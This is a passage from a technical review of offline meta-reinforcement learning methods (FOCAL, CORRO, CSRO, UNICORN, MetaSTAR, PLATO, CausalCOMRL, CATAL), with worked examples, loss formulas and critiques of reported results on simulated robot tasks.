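Leaving the actions out of the context doesn't solve the problem, because the recorded positions reveal the same habits. It can also remove evidence the agent needs. Without the action, the agent can't tell whether a robot that moved by 0.5 pushed with a = 1 on ground with friction 0.5 or with a = 0.625 on ground with friction 0.2. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) inferred tasks from states and rewards alone, and reported faster adaptation than other context-based methods on simulated manipulation tasks. But its agent collected its own data by training online, which makes this shortcut less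 of a threat.

### When the recordings fit a single task

The expert recordings also have a problem that no encoder can solve. A single reward function, r = |x′| − 3, fits both rows of the table, so the data could come from two tasks with different goals, or from one task with a goal at each end and two experts with different habits. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar described this problem in 2021 and called it MDP ambiguity. Qian and colleagues write that the recorded context "lacks sufficient identifying transitions".

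More recordings from the same experts would not help, because a model can predict every recorded reward from the position and the push, without using z. A single push in the wrong direction would distinguish the tasks, because moving from 0 to −1 gives a reward of −2 in one and −4 in the other. Experiments usually include such variety by saving data from the behaviour policy's whole training, including its poor early attempts, but it is missing when only expert demonstrations are available.

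### Three ways to train the encoder

Most remedies learn no causal graph and instead change the encoder's training signal. FOCAL, from 2020, was one of the first context-based methods to train entirely on recorded data. It compares the representations of two contexts, from tasks i and j:

same task: ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

different tasks: β / (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ⁿ + ε)

The first term pulls representations of the same task together. The second moves different tasks apart, since it is large when they are close. With β = 1, n = 2 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 9.1 for two tasks at distance 0.1 and only 0.24 for two at distance 2. Any feature that differs between the tasks can separate them in this way. In the expert recordings, the average push already puts contexts of the same task at distance 0 and the two tasks at distance 2, so learning another feature would barely reduce FOCAL's loss.

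CORRO, proposed by Yuan and Lu in 2022, is a contrastive method: the encoder learns by telling a true example from false ones. The false examples have the same state and action as the true one, but the reward and next state that another task would have produced. The loss is

−log [h(x, z) / Σ h(x\*, z)]

where h(x, z) = P(z | x)/P(z) measures how well the transition x matches z, and the sum runs over the versions x\* of the transition for all tasks. For a push to the right from 0, the rewards are −2 and −4. An encoder that uses only the push gives both versions the same score, for a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. An encoder that also uses the reward can bring the loss down to 0.

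CORRO therefore needs examples of the reward the same push would have earned in another task. It produces these false examples with a generative model or by randomising rewards. If the data contain no pushes in the wrong direction, the generative model cannot reliably predict their rewards.

CSRO, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps FOCAL's loss and adds a penalty for information about the behaviour policy. A second network q learns to predict z from a state and action alone. The penalty is

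λ · average of [log q(zᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) − log q(zⱼ | sᵢ, aᵢ)]

CSRO's penalty is large when q, a model that predicts the task representation z from a state and action, assigns a much higher probability to the z that belongs to that state and action than to a z from elsewhere. The encoder can lower the penalty by making z harder to predict from behaviour. At test time, CSRO also starts with random exploration, so that an early wrong guess about the task does not bias the data it collects.

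### The bounds behind these losses

The framework UNICORN, which *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* introduced, relates the three losses to one another. It splits each transition X into a behaviour part X_b = (s, a) and a task part X_t = (s′, r). Mutual information, written I, measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is 0 for independent variables, and 1 bit if one variable settles a question with two equally likely answers. The information in z then splits in two:

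I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b)

The first term is what z reveals about the outcome once the state and action are known, and the second is what it reveals about the state and action. UNICORN's central theorem places the information about the task M between two bounds, up to a constant:

I(Z; X_t | X_b) ≤ I(Z; M) ≤ I(Z; X)

FOCAL maximises the upper bound, which guarantees nothing about I(Z; M), while CORRO maximises the lower bound. CSRO subtracts λI(Z; X_b) from the upper bound, which moves its objective towards the lower bound as λ increases from 0 to 1.

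The line example shows the difference. Suppose each context is now a single push from position 0, and the behaviour policies push towards the goal 90% of the time. In bits, the quantities are:

| What z contains | I(Z; X_t \| X_b) | I(Z; M) | I(Z; X_b) | I(Z; X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direction of the push | 0 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| side of the goal | 0.47 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| reward alone | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

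The upper bound is 1 for both the shortcut in the first row and the correct representation in the second, so maximising it does not favour the correct one. The lower bound distinguishes them. CSRO's penalty also favours the correct representation, but still counts 0.53 bits against it, because which side the goal is on predicts the recorded pushes.

The third row shows why the words "up to a constant" matter. A reward of −2 is equally likely in both tasks, so on its own it gives no information about the goal, yet it scores as well on the lower bound as the correct representation. FOCAL counteracts this by requiring similar representations for different contexts from the same task, which is a reason to combine the two kinds of loss.

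UNICORN's self-supervised version maximises αI(Z; X) + (1 − α)I(Z; X_t | X_b). It uses FOCAL's loss for the first term and, for the second, trains a decoder to predict the reward and next state from s, a and z. A supervised version trains a classifier to identify the task from z. This targets I(Z; M) directly, but only as measured on the recordings. When the recordings come from experts, z need only encode the average push for the classifier to identify every training task correctly, so this training does not remove the shortcut.

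### Why the split is a causal claim

The split can be expressed as a small causal graph in which the behaviour policy chooses the action and the task's mechanisms then produce the next state and reward. P(s′, r | s, a) should therefore stay the same whichever policy chooses the action, while P(s, a) changes with the policy. This follows from knowledge of how the data arose and can't be proved by statistics from a single dataset. It fails if the action and outcome have a hidden common cause, as in the recorded games of Pong.

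The division between the two parts is also imprecise. If tasks differ in their dynamics or starting states, the states visited depend on the task as well as the policy. A robot on ice slides into positions that a robot on rubber rarely reaches, whichever policy controls it. UNICORN calls I(Z; X_b) the "lesser causality" because it mixes real effects of the task with traces of the behaviour policy. A method that removes all of I(Z; X_b) therefore also discards evidence about the task.

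The graph does not separate the task into its components, so z may still mix friction with the target's position. CausalCOMRL and CATAL add structure within z.

### Predicting what happens next

Two methods from 2026 rely more heavily on prediction. MetaSTAR, by Qian and colleagues, trains a world model on the recordings of all tasks:

1. An encoder compresses each state, together with the previous reward, into a vector.
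2. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes the sequence of these vectors and actions and predicts the next vector.
3. An extra element at the end of the sequence gathers information from all of it and becomes z. FOCAL's loss separates the tasks.
4. The policy trains on recorded transitions and on short imagined continuations of them. A penalty lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings do not support.

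Qian and colleagues offer a proof that z hardly depends on the behaviour policy. If the model's prediction loss is at most ε, then the distributions of z under two policies in the same task differ by at most √(2ε), on a scale from 0 to 1. But they assume that a low prediction loss also keeps z close to a distribution fixed by the task, which is much of what the proof is meant to show. Training also stops reducing the loss once it falls to 1, where the bound is 1.41 and rules nothing out because the difference can't exceed 1. The prediction in step 2 does not take z as an input, so only FOCAL's loss acts on z directly.

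The experiments are more informative because they measure how much the return drops when the context comes from a different source. For each family of tasks, Qian and colleagues trained on 30 tasks and tested on 10 held-out ones, with three random seeds. The first number in each pair is the average return with a recorded context, and the second is the average return when the agent collected its own.

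| Task family | FOCAL | CSRO | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 194, 115 | 141, 109 | 210, 140 | 236, 230 |
| Half-Cheetah, speed | −36, −57 | −38, −57 | −32, −56 | −33, −60 |
| Hopper, mass and friction | 253, 245 | 236, 242 | 296, 289 | 276, 279 |
| Walker, mass and friction | 116, 84 | 28, 54 | 103, 117 | 140, 139 |
| Point robot, sparse reward | 28, 5 | 13, 4 | 40, 6 | 42, 21 |
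| Half-Cheetah, speed, sparse reward | 242, 196 | 169, 137 | 238, 212 | 296, 260 |

On Ant, FOCAL lost 41% of its return when it had to collect its own context and UNICORN lost a third, but MetaSTAR lost almost nothing. On the point robot, which gets a reward only near its goal, even MetaSTAR lost half. On Half-Cheetah with ordinary rewards, MetaSTAR did no better than the others. For the two task families with changed dynamics, the source of the context often made little difference. MetaSTAR did worse without the previous reward as an input, especially when it collected its own context, as one would expect if the reward is the real evidence about the task.

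Qian and colleagues also tested four task families on tasks they label "OOD". MetaSTAR clearly led only in Ant, where it scored 59 on unseen directions and its rivals scored around zero or below, though it scored 269 on familiar directions. The unseen directions filled a 90° gap in the circle with training directions on both sides, so this test measured interpolation. The Half-Cheetah tests used speeds outside the training range, and MetaSTAR scored −107, close to UNICORN's −110.

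### Predicting several steps ahead

A single step may contain too little evidence. On ground with friction 0.2, a push of 1 moves the robot on a line by 0.8, and with friction 0.25 by 0.75. Noise can easily hide the difference of 0.05, but after five pushes the robots are 0.25 apart. Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train the context encoder on predictions five steps long. One network turns each state s into a vector x. A second, D, predicts the next vector from x, the action and z, then continues from its own prediction x̂. A third, R, predicts the reward. The loss is

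Σₕ γʰ (‖D(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − xₜ₊ₕ₊₁‖² + ‖R(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − rₜ₊ₕ‖²), for h = 0 to 4

A wrong z makes the prediction error grow from step to step, so training strongly favours an encoder that represents the task's dynamics. Unlike in MetaSTAR, the prediction depends directly on z. The full method adds a contrastive loss, and an offline algorithm then learns a policy that takes x and z as inputs.

Nakhaei and colleagues also bound the error in the model's estimate of a policy's value:

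|V_true − V_model| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²

Here ε_R and ε_P are the errors in the rewards and transition probabilities, and R_max is the largest reward. Each error is the sum of three parts: the error from information missing from the vector x, the model's error even when given the true task, and the error from using z in place of the true task. The third part was the largest in most of the experiments, which supports the effort spent on the encoder. The bound is a weak guarantee, because with γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, a transition error of only 0.01 adds 99 to it, and the largest possible return is 100.

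The experiments covered nine families of simulated robots, each with 20 training tasks, 10 held-out tasks, and 10 more test tasks with values absent from training. The agent started with z = 0 and updated it at every step from its own experience. After a few episodes on the held-out tasks, the new method had the highest average return in all nine families. Its lead was largest for a robotic finger that must spin an object at a target speed, where it averaged 967 and the next-best method averaged 632.

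The next table shows returns in the first episode on values absent from training, with 95% confidence intervals over six seeds.

| Task family | Unseen values | Best rival | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, speed | gaps between training ranges | 623 ± 156 | 756 ± 93 |
| Finger, speed | gaps between training ranges | 823 ± 32 | 948 ± 9 |
| Walker, speed | gaps between training ranges | 767 ± 24 | 773 ± 57 |
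| Hopper, mass | out of range | 551 ± 11 | 583 ± 4 |
| Walker, friction | out of range | 485 ± 25 | 474 ± 30 |
| Half-Cheetah, length and speed | out of range | 849 ± 24 | 866 ± 20 |
| Finger, length and speed | out of range | 846 ± 18 | 887 ± 12 |
| Walker, length and speed | out of range | 706 ± 36 | 788 ± 28 |

In the ninth family, Ant, training covered all directions, so the angles presented as new have different values but point in directions already covered. In the families whose tasks were outside the training range, the method usually helped, but mostly by less than 10%.

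Some of the gain may come from better state features rather than from the task representation z. The policy also receives the learned vector x in place of the raw state, which could raise returns even if z were the same. A longer prediction horizon alone does not explain the result, because a competing method that predicted several steps ahead in the raw state scored only 528 on the finger's speed tasks. The study also does not compare recorded and self-collected contexts, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from resistance to the behaviour-policy shortcut.

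New kinds of task remain difficult. After training on 10 kinds of manipulation task from Meta-World, the method succeeded in 15% of trials on five new kinds, compared with 5.5% for the best competing method. After training on 45 kinds, the success rates were 24% and 18%.

### When the policy has never seen such a task

Even a perfect encoder leaves a problem that the behaviour-policy shortcut does not cause. If an out-of-range task produces a z unlike any in training, the policy has never learned how to act on it. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called PLATO. It uses CSRO's encoder and moves each training representation away from the centre c of all of them:

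z_new = z + ασ(d/d̄)² n

where d is the distance of z from c, d̄ the average distance, σ the spread of these distances, n the direction from c to z, and α a chosen strength. With d̄ = 1, σ = 0.2 and α = 1.5, a representation at distance 1 moves out by 0.3, and one at distance 1.5 by 0.675. Tasks near the edge thus move furthest.

Ten learned models then simulate two to five steps of the invented task, and the policy trains on these steps. Each step has the weight 1/(1 + λu), where u is the disagreement among the models. With λ = 4 and u = 0.25, a step has half weight. The critic trains only on real data, so that errors in the simulated steps don't distort its value estimates.

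Jeong and colleagues compared PLATO with five other methods in eight task families. They trained on 20 tasks and tested on 10 outside the training range, using five seeds. In Half-Cheetah, for example, the target speeds were 1.1 to 3.0 in training and 0.1 to 0.5 or 3.6 to 4.0 in testing. CSRO is the most useful comparison because it has the same encoder as PLATO.

| Task family | Training tasks: CSRO, PLATO | Out-of-range: CSRO, PLATO | Out-of-range: best other rival |
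|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 547, 617 | −17, 139 | 68 |
| Ant, goal position | −214, −215 | −527, −472 | −480 |
| Half-Cheetah, speed | −68, −61 | −188, −179 | −199 |
| Humanoid, direction | 632, 858 | 624, 806 | 687 |
| Hopper, mass | 556, 584 | 494, 508 | 467 |
| Hopper, friction | 584, 526 | 358, 369 | 366 |
| Walker, mass | 311, 507 | 315, 401 | 366 |
| Walker, friction | 386, 682 | 361, 649 | 454 |

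PLATO had the highest average return on out-of-range tasks in every family, although four of its leads over the best rival were smaller than the variation between seeds. Its largest gains were not specific to out-of-range tasks. In the Walker friction family, it beat CSRO by 288 on out-of-range tasks and by 296 on training tasks, so the imagined data seem to have improved the policy in general. The two Ant families are better evidence for the intended effect, because the gain there was larger on out-of-range tasks than on training tasks. PLATO still lost most of its return on unseen Ant directions.

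The method also depends on new tasks being further out than the training tasks. When Jeong and colleagues trained Ant on distant goals and tested it on nearer ones, moving the representations in a random direction worked better than moving them outwards. In a reaching task for a robot arm, PLATO succeeded in 53% of trials just outside the training region, compared with 43% for the best competing method. At nearly twice the training radius, no method succeeded in more than 10% of trials.

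PLATO's test contexts come from the same kind of policy as its training contexts, so its results can't show whether it relies on the behaviour-policy shortcut. Of the three studies, only MetaSTAR measures this problem directly. None of them isolates recombined tasks, where knowing which factor affects what should matter most.

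## A causal graph inside the task encoder

FOCAL, CORRO and MetaSTAR train an encoder to tell tasks apart, but not to model how the components of a task depend on one another. In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed CausalCOMRL, which adds a causal graph to the context encoder to represent these dependencies. They argue that earlier encoders link task components that correlate only through a confounder, and that the policy performs worse when the confounder differs in a new task.

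The design comes from outside reinforcement learning. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) learns a graph over the contents of images, such as a lamp and a shadow. *DAG-GNN* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides a penalty that keeps a learned graph free of cycles.

### From the context to the task representation

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input into a probability distribution over short vectors, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the input from a vector sampled from that distribution. CausalCOMRL adds a causal layer between the two:

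1. The encoder receives a context τ and side information u about the goal, the states, the actions and the rewards. Each of these four parts is a random draw from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the corresponding values in the context.
2. The encoder outputs a vector ε with 16 entries. A penalty keeps them close to independent standard normal variables.
3. The causal layer mixes the entries of ε according to the graph. The result is z.
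4. The decoder reconstructs the context from z.
5. After this training, the encoder and the graph stay fixed, and soft actor-critic trains a policy π(a | s, z) on the recordings.

In a test task, the agent computes z from a recorded trajectory and then acts.

The causal layer is a linear structural causal model, in which each entry of z is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise:

z = Aᵀz + ε, and therefore z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε

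The matrix A holds the weights of the arrows, with the weight of the arrow from zⱼ to zᵢ in row j and column i. Aᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix. With two dimensions and a single arrow of weight 0.5 from z₁ to z₂,

z₁ = ε₁

z₂ = ε₂ + 0.5ε₁

If ε = (2, 1), then z = (2, 2). Raising ε₁ by 1 raises z₁ by 1 and z₂ by 0.5, whereas raising ε₂ changes only z₂.

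In AdaRL and FOCUS, time order fixes the direction of every arrow. The entries of z all describe the same task at once, so time order cannot fix the direction of the arrows between them, and the arrows could form a cycle.

### The acyclicity penalty

A learner cannot check every possible graph for cycles, because the number of graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Yu and colleagues instead use a formula that gradient descent can minimise, a variant of one that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018:

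H(A) = tr[(I + (c/n) A ⊙ A)ⁿ] − n

Here n is the number of variables, c is a positive constant, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A ⊙ A squares every weight, so positive and negative weights cannot cancel. In the k-th power of this matrix of squares, a variable's diagonal entry is positive exactly when a path of k arrows leads from that variable back to itself. Multiplying out the formula gives a sum over all path lengths up to n, and the shortest cycle among n variables has at most n arrows. H(A) is therefore 0 if the graph has no cycle and positive if it has one.

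With n = 2 and c = 1, a single arrow of weight 0.5 becomes 0.125 after squaring and halving. It lies off the diagonal, so both diagonal entries of the squared matrix are still 1, and H = 2 − 2 = 0. A reverse arrow of the same weight adds 0.125² = 0.015625 to each diagonal entry, so H = 0.03125.

H penalises only cycles, so it would also be 0 for a single arrow of weight 100. AdaRL's loss includes a term that grows with the number of arrows, but CausalCOMRL's does not. An acyclic graph over CausalCOMRL's 16 dimensions can contain up to 120 arrows.

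Yu and colleagues raise the weight of the penalty step by step during training, which forces H towards 0. Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty's weight at 0.3. With their settings (n = 16 and c = 4), a pair of opposite arrows of weight 0.5 adds about 0.3 to the loss, but a pair of weight 0.1 adds less than 0.0005. The learned graph may therefore still contain weak cycles.

### The other losses

The objective of the autoencoder itself comes down to three terms, as Yang and colleagues prove for CausalVAE:

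- the error in reconstructing the context from z;
- a penalty on the difference between the distribution of ε and a standard normal distribution;
- a penalty on the difference between the distribution of each zᵢ and one that depends on the matching entry uᵢ of the side information.

Both penalties use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two normal distributions of variance 1, it is half the squared difference of their means. In CausalVAE, the target for zᵢ has mean uᵢ and variance 1. If the encoder gives zᵢ a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and uᵢ is 1.5, the penalty is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. CausalCOMRL's definition does not specify how the target's mean and variance depend on uᵢ.

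A further loss fits the graph to the side information directly:

L_u = average of ‖u − σ(Aᵀu)‖²

The logistic function σ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. This suits CausalVAE, whose side information consists of yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person in a photograph is smiling and whether their mouth is open. If the arrow from the smiling label to the mouth-open label has weight 4, the predicted mouth-open value for a smiling person is σ(4) = 0.98, close to the correct value of 1.

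σ only outputs values between 0 and 1, but states, actions and rewards can fall outside that range. Rewards in Half-Cheetah, for example, are usually negative. Unless the rewards are rescaled first, a reward of −2 gives a squared error of at least 4 whatever the graph. Zhang and colleagues introduce L_u so that "different tasks correspond to different causal graphs", but all tasks share a single set of weights A, so the graph's arrows are the same for every task and only z can vary.

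The remaining losses separate the tasks. One compares a representation zᵢ with zⱼ from the same task and zₖ from another task:

max(0, ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² − ‖zᵢ − zₖ‖² + m), where m = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)

With squared distances of 0.5 within the task and 0.8 between tasks, m is 0.61 and the loss is 0.31. If the squared distance between tasks rises to 2, the loss falls to 0. A second loss is meant to push apart the tasks that are easiest to confuse, but the published formula is the inverse of the largest squared distance between tasks, so two tasks close together have no effect on it.

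The last loss is contrastive, like CORRO's. The encoder has to match two contexts from the same task and reject false ones. Zhang and colleagues make the false contexts by adding random noise to a real context, so the encoder can succeed by recognising noise without learning how tasks differ. They derive the loss from a lower bound on I(Z; M), the information Z carries about the task M, but the derivation assumes the false contexts come from other tasks.

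### Comparison with earlier methods

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalCOMRL on four families of tasks, each with 20 training tasks, 20 test tasks and five random seeds. The targets vary in Ant and Half-Cheetah, and the physical properties of the robot vary in Hopper and Walker. The weights of the losses were the same in all four. The rivals were FOCAL, CORRO and a version of PEARL that learns from recordings. These are the average returns at the end of training:

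| Tasks | Offline PEARL | FOCAL | CORRO | CausalCOMRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, training | 14.9 ± 5.2 | 169.7 ± 22.2 | 235.7 ± 26.4 | 246.8 ± 24.6 |
| Ant, test | −23.7 ± 10.9 | 112.0 ± 29.8 | 146.9 ± 23.9 | 141.6 ± 17.7 |
| Half-Cheetah, training | −168.1 ± 10.4 | −112.0 ± 9.8 | −33.2 ± 1.5 | −37.9 ± 2.4 |
| Half-Cheetah, test | −183.8 ± 6.3 | −115.3 ± 8.2 | −37.7 ± 3.0 | −35.0 ± 1.2 |
| Hopper, training | 265.0 ± 17.3 | 213.7 ± 23.0 | 277.1 ± 5.5 | 291.7 ± 15.7 |
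| Hopper, test | 255.9 ± 13.2 | 196.5 ± 21.6 | 250.8 ± 7.4 | 305.8 ± 13.4 |
| Walker, training | 356.1 ± 64.6 | 312.4 ± 38.5 | 355.1 ± 78.2 | 448.5 ± 17.3 |
| Walker, test | 358.4 ± 61.0 | 318.6 ± 57.2 | 368.1 ± 66.4 | 426.7 ± 26.3 |

On the test tasks, CausalCOMRL clearly leads only in Hopper, where it scores 20% more than the best rival. Its lead of 59 in Walker is smaller than the variation between CORRO's runs. In Ant and Half-Cheetah, CausalCOMRL and CORRO score about the same. The comparison leaves out CSRO and UNICORN, the earlier remedies for the behaviour-policy shortcut.

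If the causal graph helped with generalisation in particular, we would expect CausalCOMRL to lose less return than its rivals between training and test tasks. The three stronger methods show a large drop only in the Ant family, where CausalCOMRL loses 43% of its return, CORRO 38% and FOCAL 34%.

### What changes without the causal layer

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the causal encoder with the encoder of an ordinary autoencoder. They trained each encoder with and without the losses that separate tasks, and measured returns on the test tasks.

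| Encoder | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| causal, with separating losses | 305.8 ± 13.4 | 426.7 ± 26.3 | 141.6 ± 17.7 | −35.0 ± 1.2 |
| ordinary, with separating losses | 310.7 ± 15.3 | 365.0 ± 86.0 | 112.6 ± 24.3 | −52.2 ± 3.7 |
| causal alone | 297.3 ± 23.5 | 416.0 ± 14.7 | 90.0 ± 13.4 | −36.2 ± 2.0 |
| ordinary alone | 285.6 ± 20.4 | 421.6 ± 30.1 | −3.1 ± 14.1 | −89.2 ± 8.2 |

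With the separating losses, the causal encoder clearly improves the score in Half-Cheetah and probably improves it in Ant. In Walker, the gain of 62 is smaller than the variation of ±86 between runs of the ordinary encoder, and in Hopper the ordinary encoder scores slightly higher. Without those losses, the causal encoder scores 93 higher in Ant and 53 higher in Half-Cheetah, but again makes no clear difference in Hopper or Walker.

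CausalCOMRL's largest leads over other methods were in Hopper and Walker, but the ordinary autoencoder alone beats the best rival in both, by 285.6 to 255.9 in Hopper and 421.6 to 368.1 in Walker. Most of those leads must therefore come from something all four versions share, perhaps the training to reconstruct the context or the way the policy learns. In Ant and Half-Cheetah the causal encoder does help, but it only brings the method level with CORRO, which has no causal graph.

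The gains in Ant and Half-Cheetah may not come from the graph either. An ordinary encoder could learn to compute anything that a linear layer can, so the benefit has to come from the training signals that accompany the layer. One of these is the side information u, which includes the goal. An ordinary autoencoder does not take u as input, so replacing the causal encoder with one probably removed u along with the graph. The causal encoder helped in Ant and Half-Cheetah, where tasks differ in their goal, whereas tasks in Hopper and Walker differ in mass and similar properties, which u does not include.

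Cong and colleagues say that CausalCOMRL depends on annotated task factors. That description fits the goal better than the other three parts of u, which are only summaries of the context. Because the encoder takes u as an input, the agent also needs the goal, or an estimate of it, in each test task.

CausalVAE's experiments separate the effect of the labels from that of the causal layer. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each learned dimension was related to its label, on a scale from 0 to 100%. On images of a pendulum, a lamp and a shadow, CausalVAE scored 95.1%, a model with the same labels but no causal layer scored 93.8%, and a version of CausalVAE without labels scored only 21.2%. On a second set of synthetic images, the model without the causal layer scored slightly higher than CausalVAE, at 75.5% against 72.1%. The match between dimensions and concepts therefore came almost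 entirely from the labels. The equivalent experiment for CausalCOMRL would keep u and all the losses but set every arrow weight to 0.

### What the nodes stand for

CausalVAE uses labels to give each node a meaning. Yang and colleagues prove that each dimension matches its labelled concept up to rescaling and a shift, under conditions including a decoder that loses no information. But the theorem does not guarantee that the learned arrows are correct, because its definition of equivalent models places no condition on the adjacency matrix A.

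Later causal autoencoders also use labels. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (2023) calls supervision critical for matching the representation to the true factors, and *FlexCausal* (2026) gives its encoder both the image and a label.

CausalCOMRL has 16 nodes and only four kinds of side information, so the nodes cannot correspond one to one to goal, state, action and reward. Nor do most of these quantities describe the task. The average action in a recording depends on the behaviour policy as much as on the task. In the earlier example with goals at −3 and 3 on a line, the expert recordings give these averages:

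| Task | Goal | Position reached | Push | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal left | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| goal right | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The goal, the positions and the pushes are perfectly correlated. A graph with arrows from goal to push to position fits these averages, but so does one with both arrows reversed. The first graph is more plausible, but it describes only how the experts made the recordings. Its arrow from goal to push disappears under random exploration, where the goal doesn't affect the pushes.

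In Hopper and Walker, u also omits a common cause, the robot's mass. Mass affects the robot's movements and rewards, and it affects the actions through the training of the behaviour policy. *FlexCausal* explicitly assumes causal sufficiency for its latent variables. If the nodes of CausalCOMRL represent states, actions and rewards but not mass, this assumption fails, and the graph may need arrows that don't correspond to direct effects.

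If u is uninformative, the other losses do not determine the direction of an arrow. Suppose ε is standard normal and the true graph has an arrow of weight 0.5 from z₁ to z₂. Then z₁ has variance 1, z₂ has variance 1.25, and their covariance is 0.5. Multiplying z₁ by √1.25 and dividing z₂ by √1.25 swaps the two variances and leaves the covariance unchanged. The rescaled variables have the same distribution that an arrow of weight 0.5 from z₂ to z₁ would produce. The decoder can undo the rescaling, so it reconstructs the context equally well with either graph, and the acyclicity penalty is 0 for both.

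It is also unclear which arrows a correct graph over task factors would contain. In Ant and Half-Cheetah, only one factor varies, so there is nothing to connect it to. In Hopper and Walker, several properties vary, but the friction of the ground does not affect the mass of the robot. If the task designer also chooses these properties independently, the correct graph has no arrows. A is then 0 and z equals ε, so the causal layer has no effect.

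Zhang and colleagues do not compare the learned graph with a true one. Yang and colleagues made this comparison for four attributes of faces. After first fitting the graph to the labels alone, they found that it converged to the graph they took as correct. They also intervened on the learned variables. Changing the pendulum's angle moved its shadow in the generated image as physics requires, and opening or closing a mouth did not change whether the person smiled. One could run a similar experiment with CausalCOMRL by setting one entry of z, letting the change spread along the arrows, and checking whether the decoder's reconstructed context changes as it would in the simulator.

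The survey *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021) points out that DAG-GNN assumes faithfulness, which recordings from well-trained policies can violate, as in the cruise control example.

### Testing the claim about confounders

As further evidence for the causal encoder, Zhang and colleagues present t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane, keeping neighbours together where possible. They took 200 transitions from each Half-Cheetah test task and coloured the points by target speed. CausalCOMRL's points form more clearly separated groups than those of PEARL, FOCAL and CORRO.

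The plots support the claim that z distinguishes the tasks, which the separating losses train it to do. They cannot show why, because all the points come from recordings and an encoder that recognises the behaviour policy also produces neat groups. The plots also cannot show whether each dimension has its own meaning, because t-SNE uses only the distances between points, which a rotation of z leaves unchanged. When Cong and colleagues varied mass and friction together, for example, CORRO's representations distinguished the tasks without separating the two factors.

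The returns do not test the claim about confounders either, because none of the four families contains a confounder that the researchers introduced in training and changed for the test. The test tasks are labelled "OOD", but they are held-out tasks, a setup that *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (2026) describes as the field's standard problem. In Hopper and Half-Cheetah, CausalCOMRL scored slightly higher on the test tasks than on the training tasks, which suggests that the test tasks there were no harder.

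CausalCOMRL is also exposed to the behaviour-policy shortcut, because its decoder must reconstruct the whole context, including the actions, from z. This favours a high I(Z; X), the upper bound in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The test contexts are also recordings, so the experiments could not show whether the encoder relies on the shortcut.

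Ding and colleagues swapped a correlation between training and testing in driving and robot-arm tasks, and the same design could directly test whether CausalCOMRL's causal graph removes spurious correlations. For Half-Cheetah, the training tasks could mostly pair heavy robots with slow target speeds and light robots with fast ones, with enough exceptions to tell the two factors apart. The test tasks would reverse the pairing while keeping every mass and speed within the training range. If the graph does remove spurious correlations, CausalCOMRL should lose less of its return under this reversal than the same encoder with its arrow weights set to 0.

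## One dimension for each factor that varies

CausalCOMRL connects the dimensions of the task representation z with arrows. CATAL, which Cong and colleagues published a year later, omits the arrows and is designed to give each factor that varies between tasks, such as friction or target position, its own dimension. This suits the standard robot tasks better, because friction and target position do not affect each other there.

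*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) defines a disentangled representation as one in which each factor corresponds to exactly one dimension or group of dimensions, so that changing one factor leaves the other dimensions unchanged.

### What can go wrong when factors mix

Suppose again that a robot starts at 0 on a line, the friction is 0.2 or 0.5, and the target is at 1 or 2. Let f be 0 on smooth ground and 1 on rough ground, and let t be 0 for the near target and 1 for the far one. These combinations give four tasks. The agent trains on the first three and then encounters the fourth.

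| Task | Separate: f, t | Mixed: f + t, f − t | Right push |
|---|---|---|---|
| smooth, near | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| rough, near | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| smooth, far | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 2.5 |
| rough, far (unseen) | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 4 |

Both representations contain the same information. The unseen task has only familiar values in the separate representation, but in the mixed one its first value is 2, and no training task had a first value above 1. Mixing therefore puts a task that only recombines familiar values outside the policy's training range, where a neural network is less reliable.

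Separate dimensions do not guarantee the right action either. A policy that adds the effects of friction and target would choose 2 + 2.5 − 1.25 = 3.25, and the robot would stop at 1.625. A linear policy makes this mistake with both representations, so any benefit of separate dimensions depends on how a nonlinear network generalises.

An encoder can also miss a factor. On Half-Cheetah, Cong and colleagues found that CORRO's representations clearly separated tasks that differed only in target speed, but overlapped heavily for tasks that differed only in the robot's mass.

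### Penalising dependence between dimensions

CATAL's encoder turns each transition into a normal distribution over z. Its decoder predicts the next state and reward from the state, the action and z, so z does not have to encode the action, unlike in CausalCOMRL.

The first of CATAL's additions is a penalty on statistical dependence between dimensions, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

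HSIC(zᵢ, zⱼ) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

1. For a batch of n samples, the matrix K records how similar each pair of samples is in dimension i.
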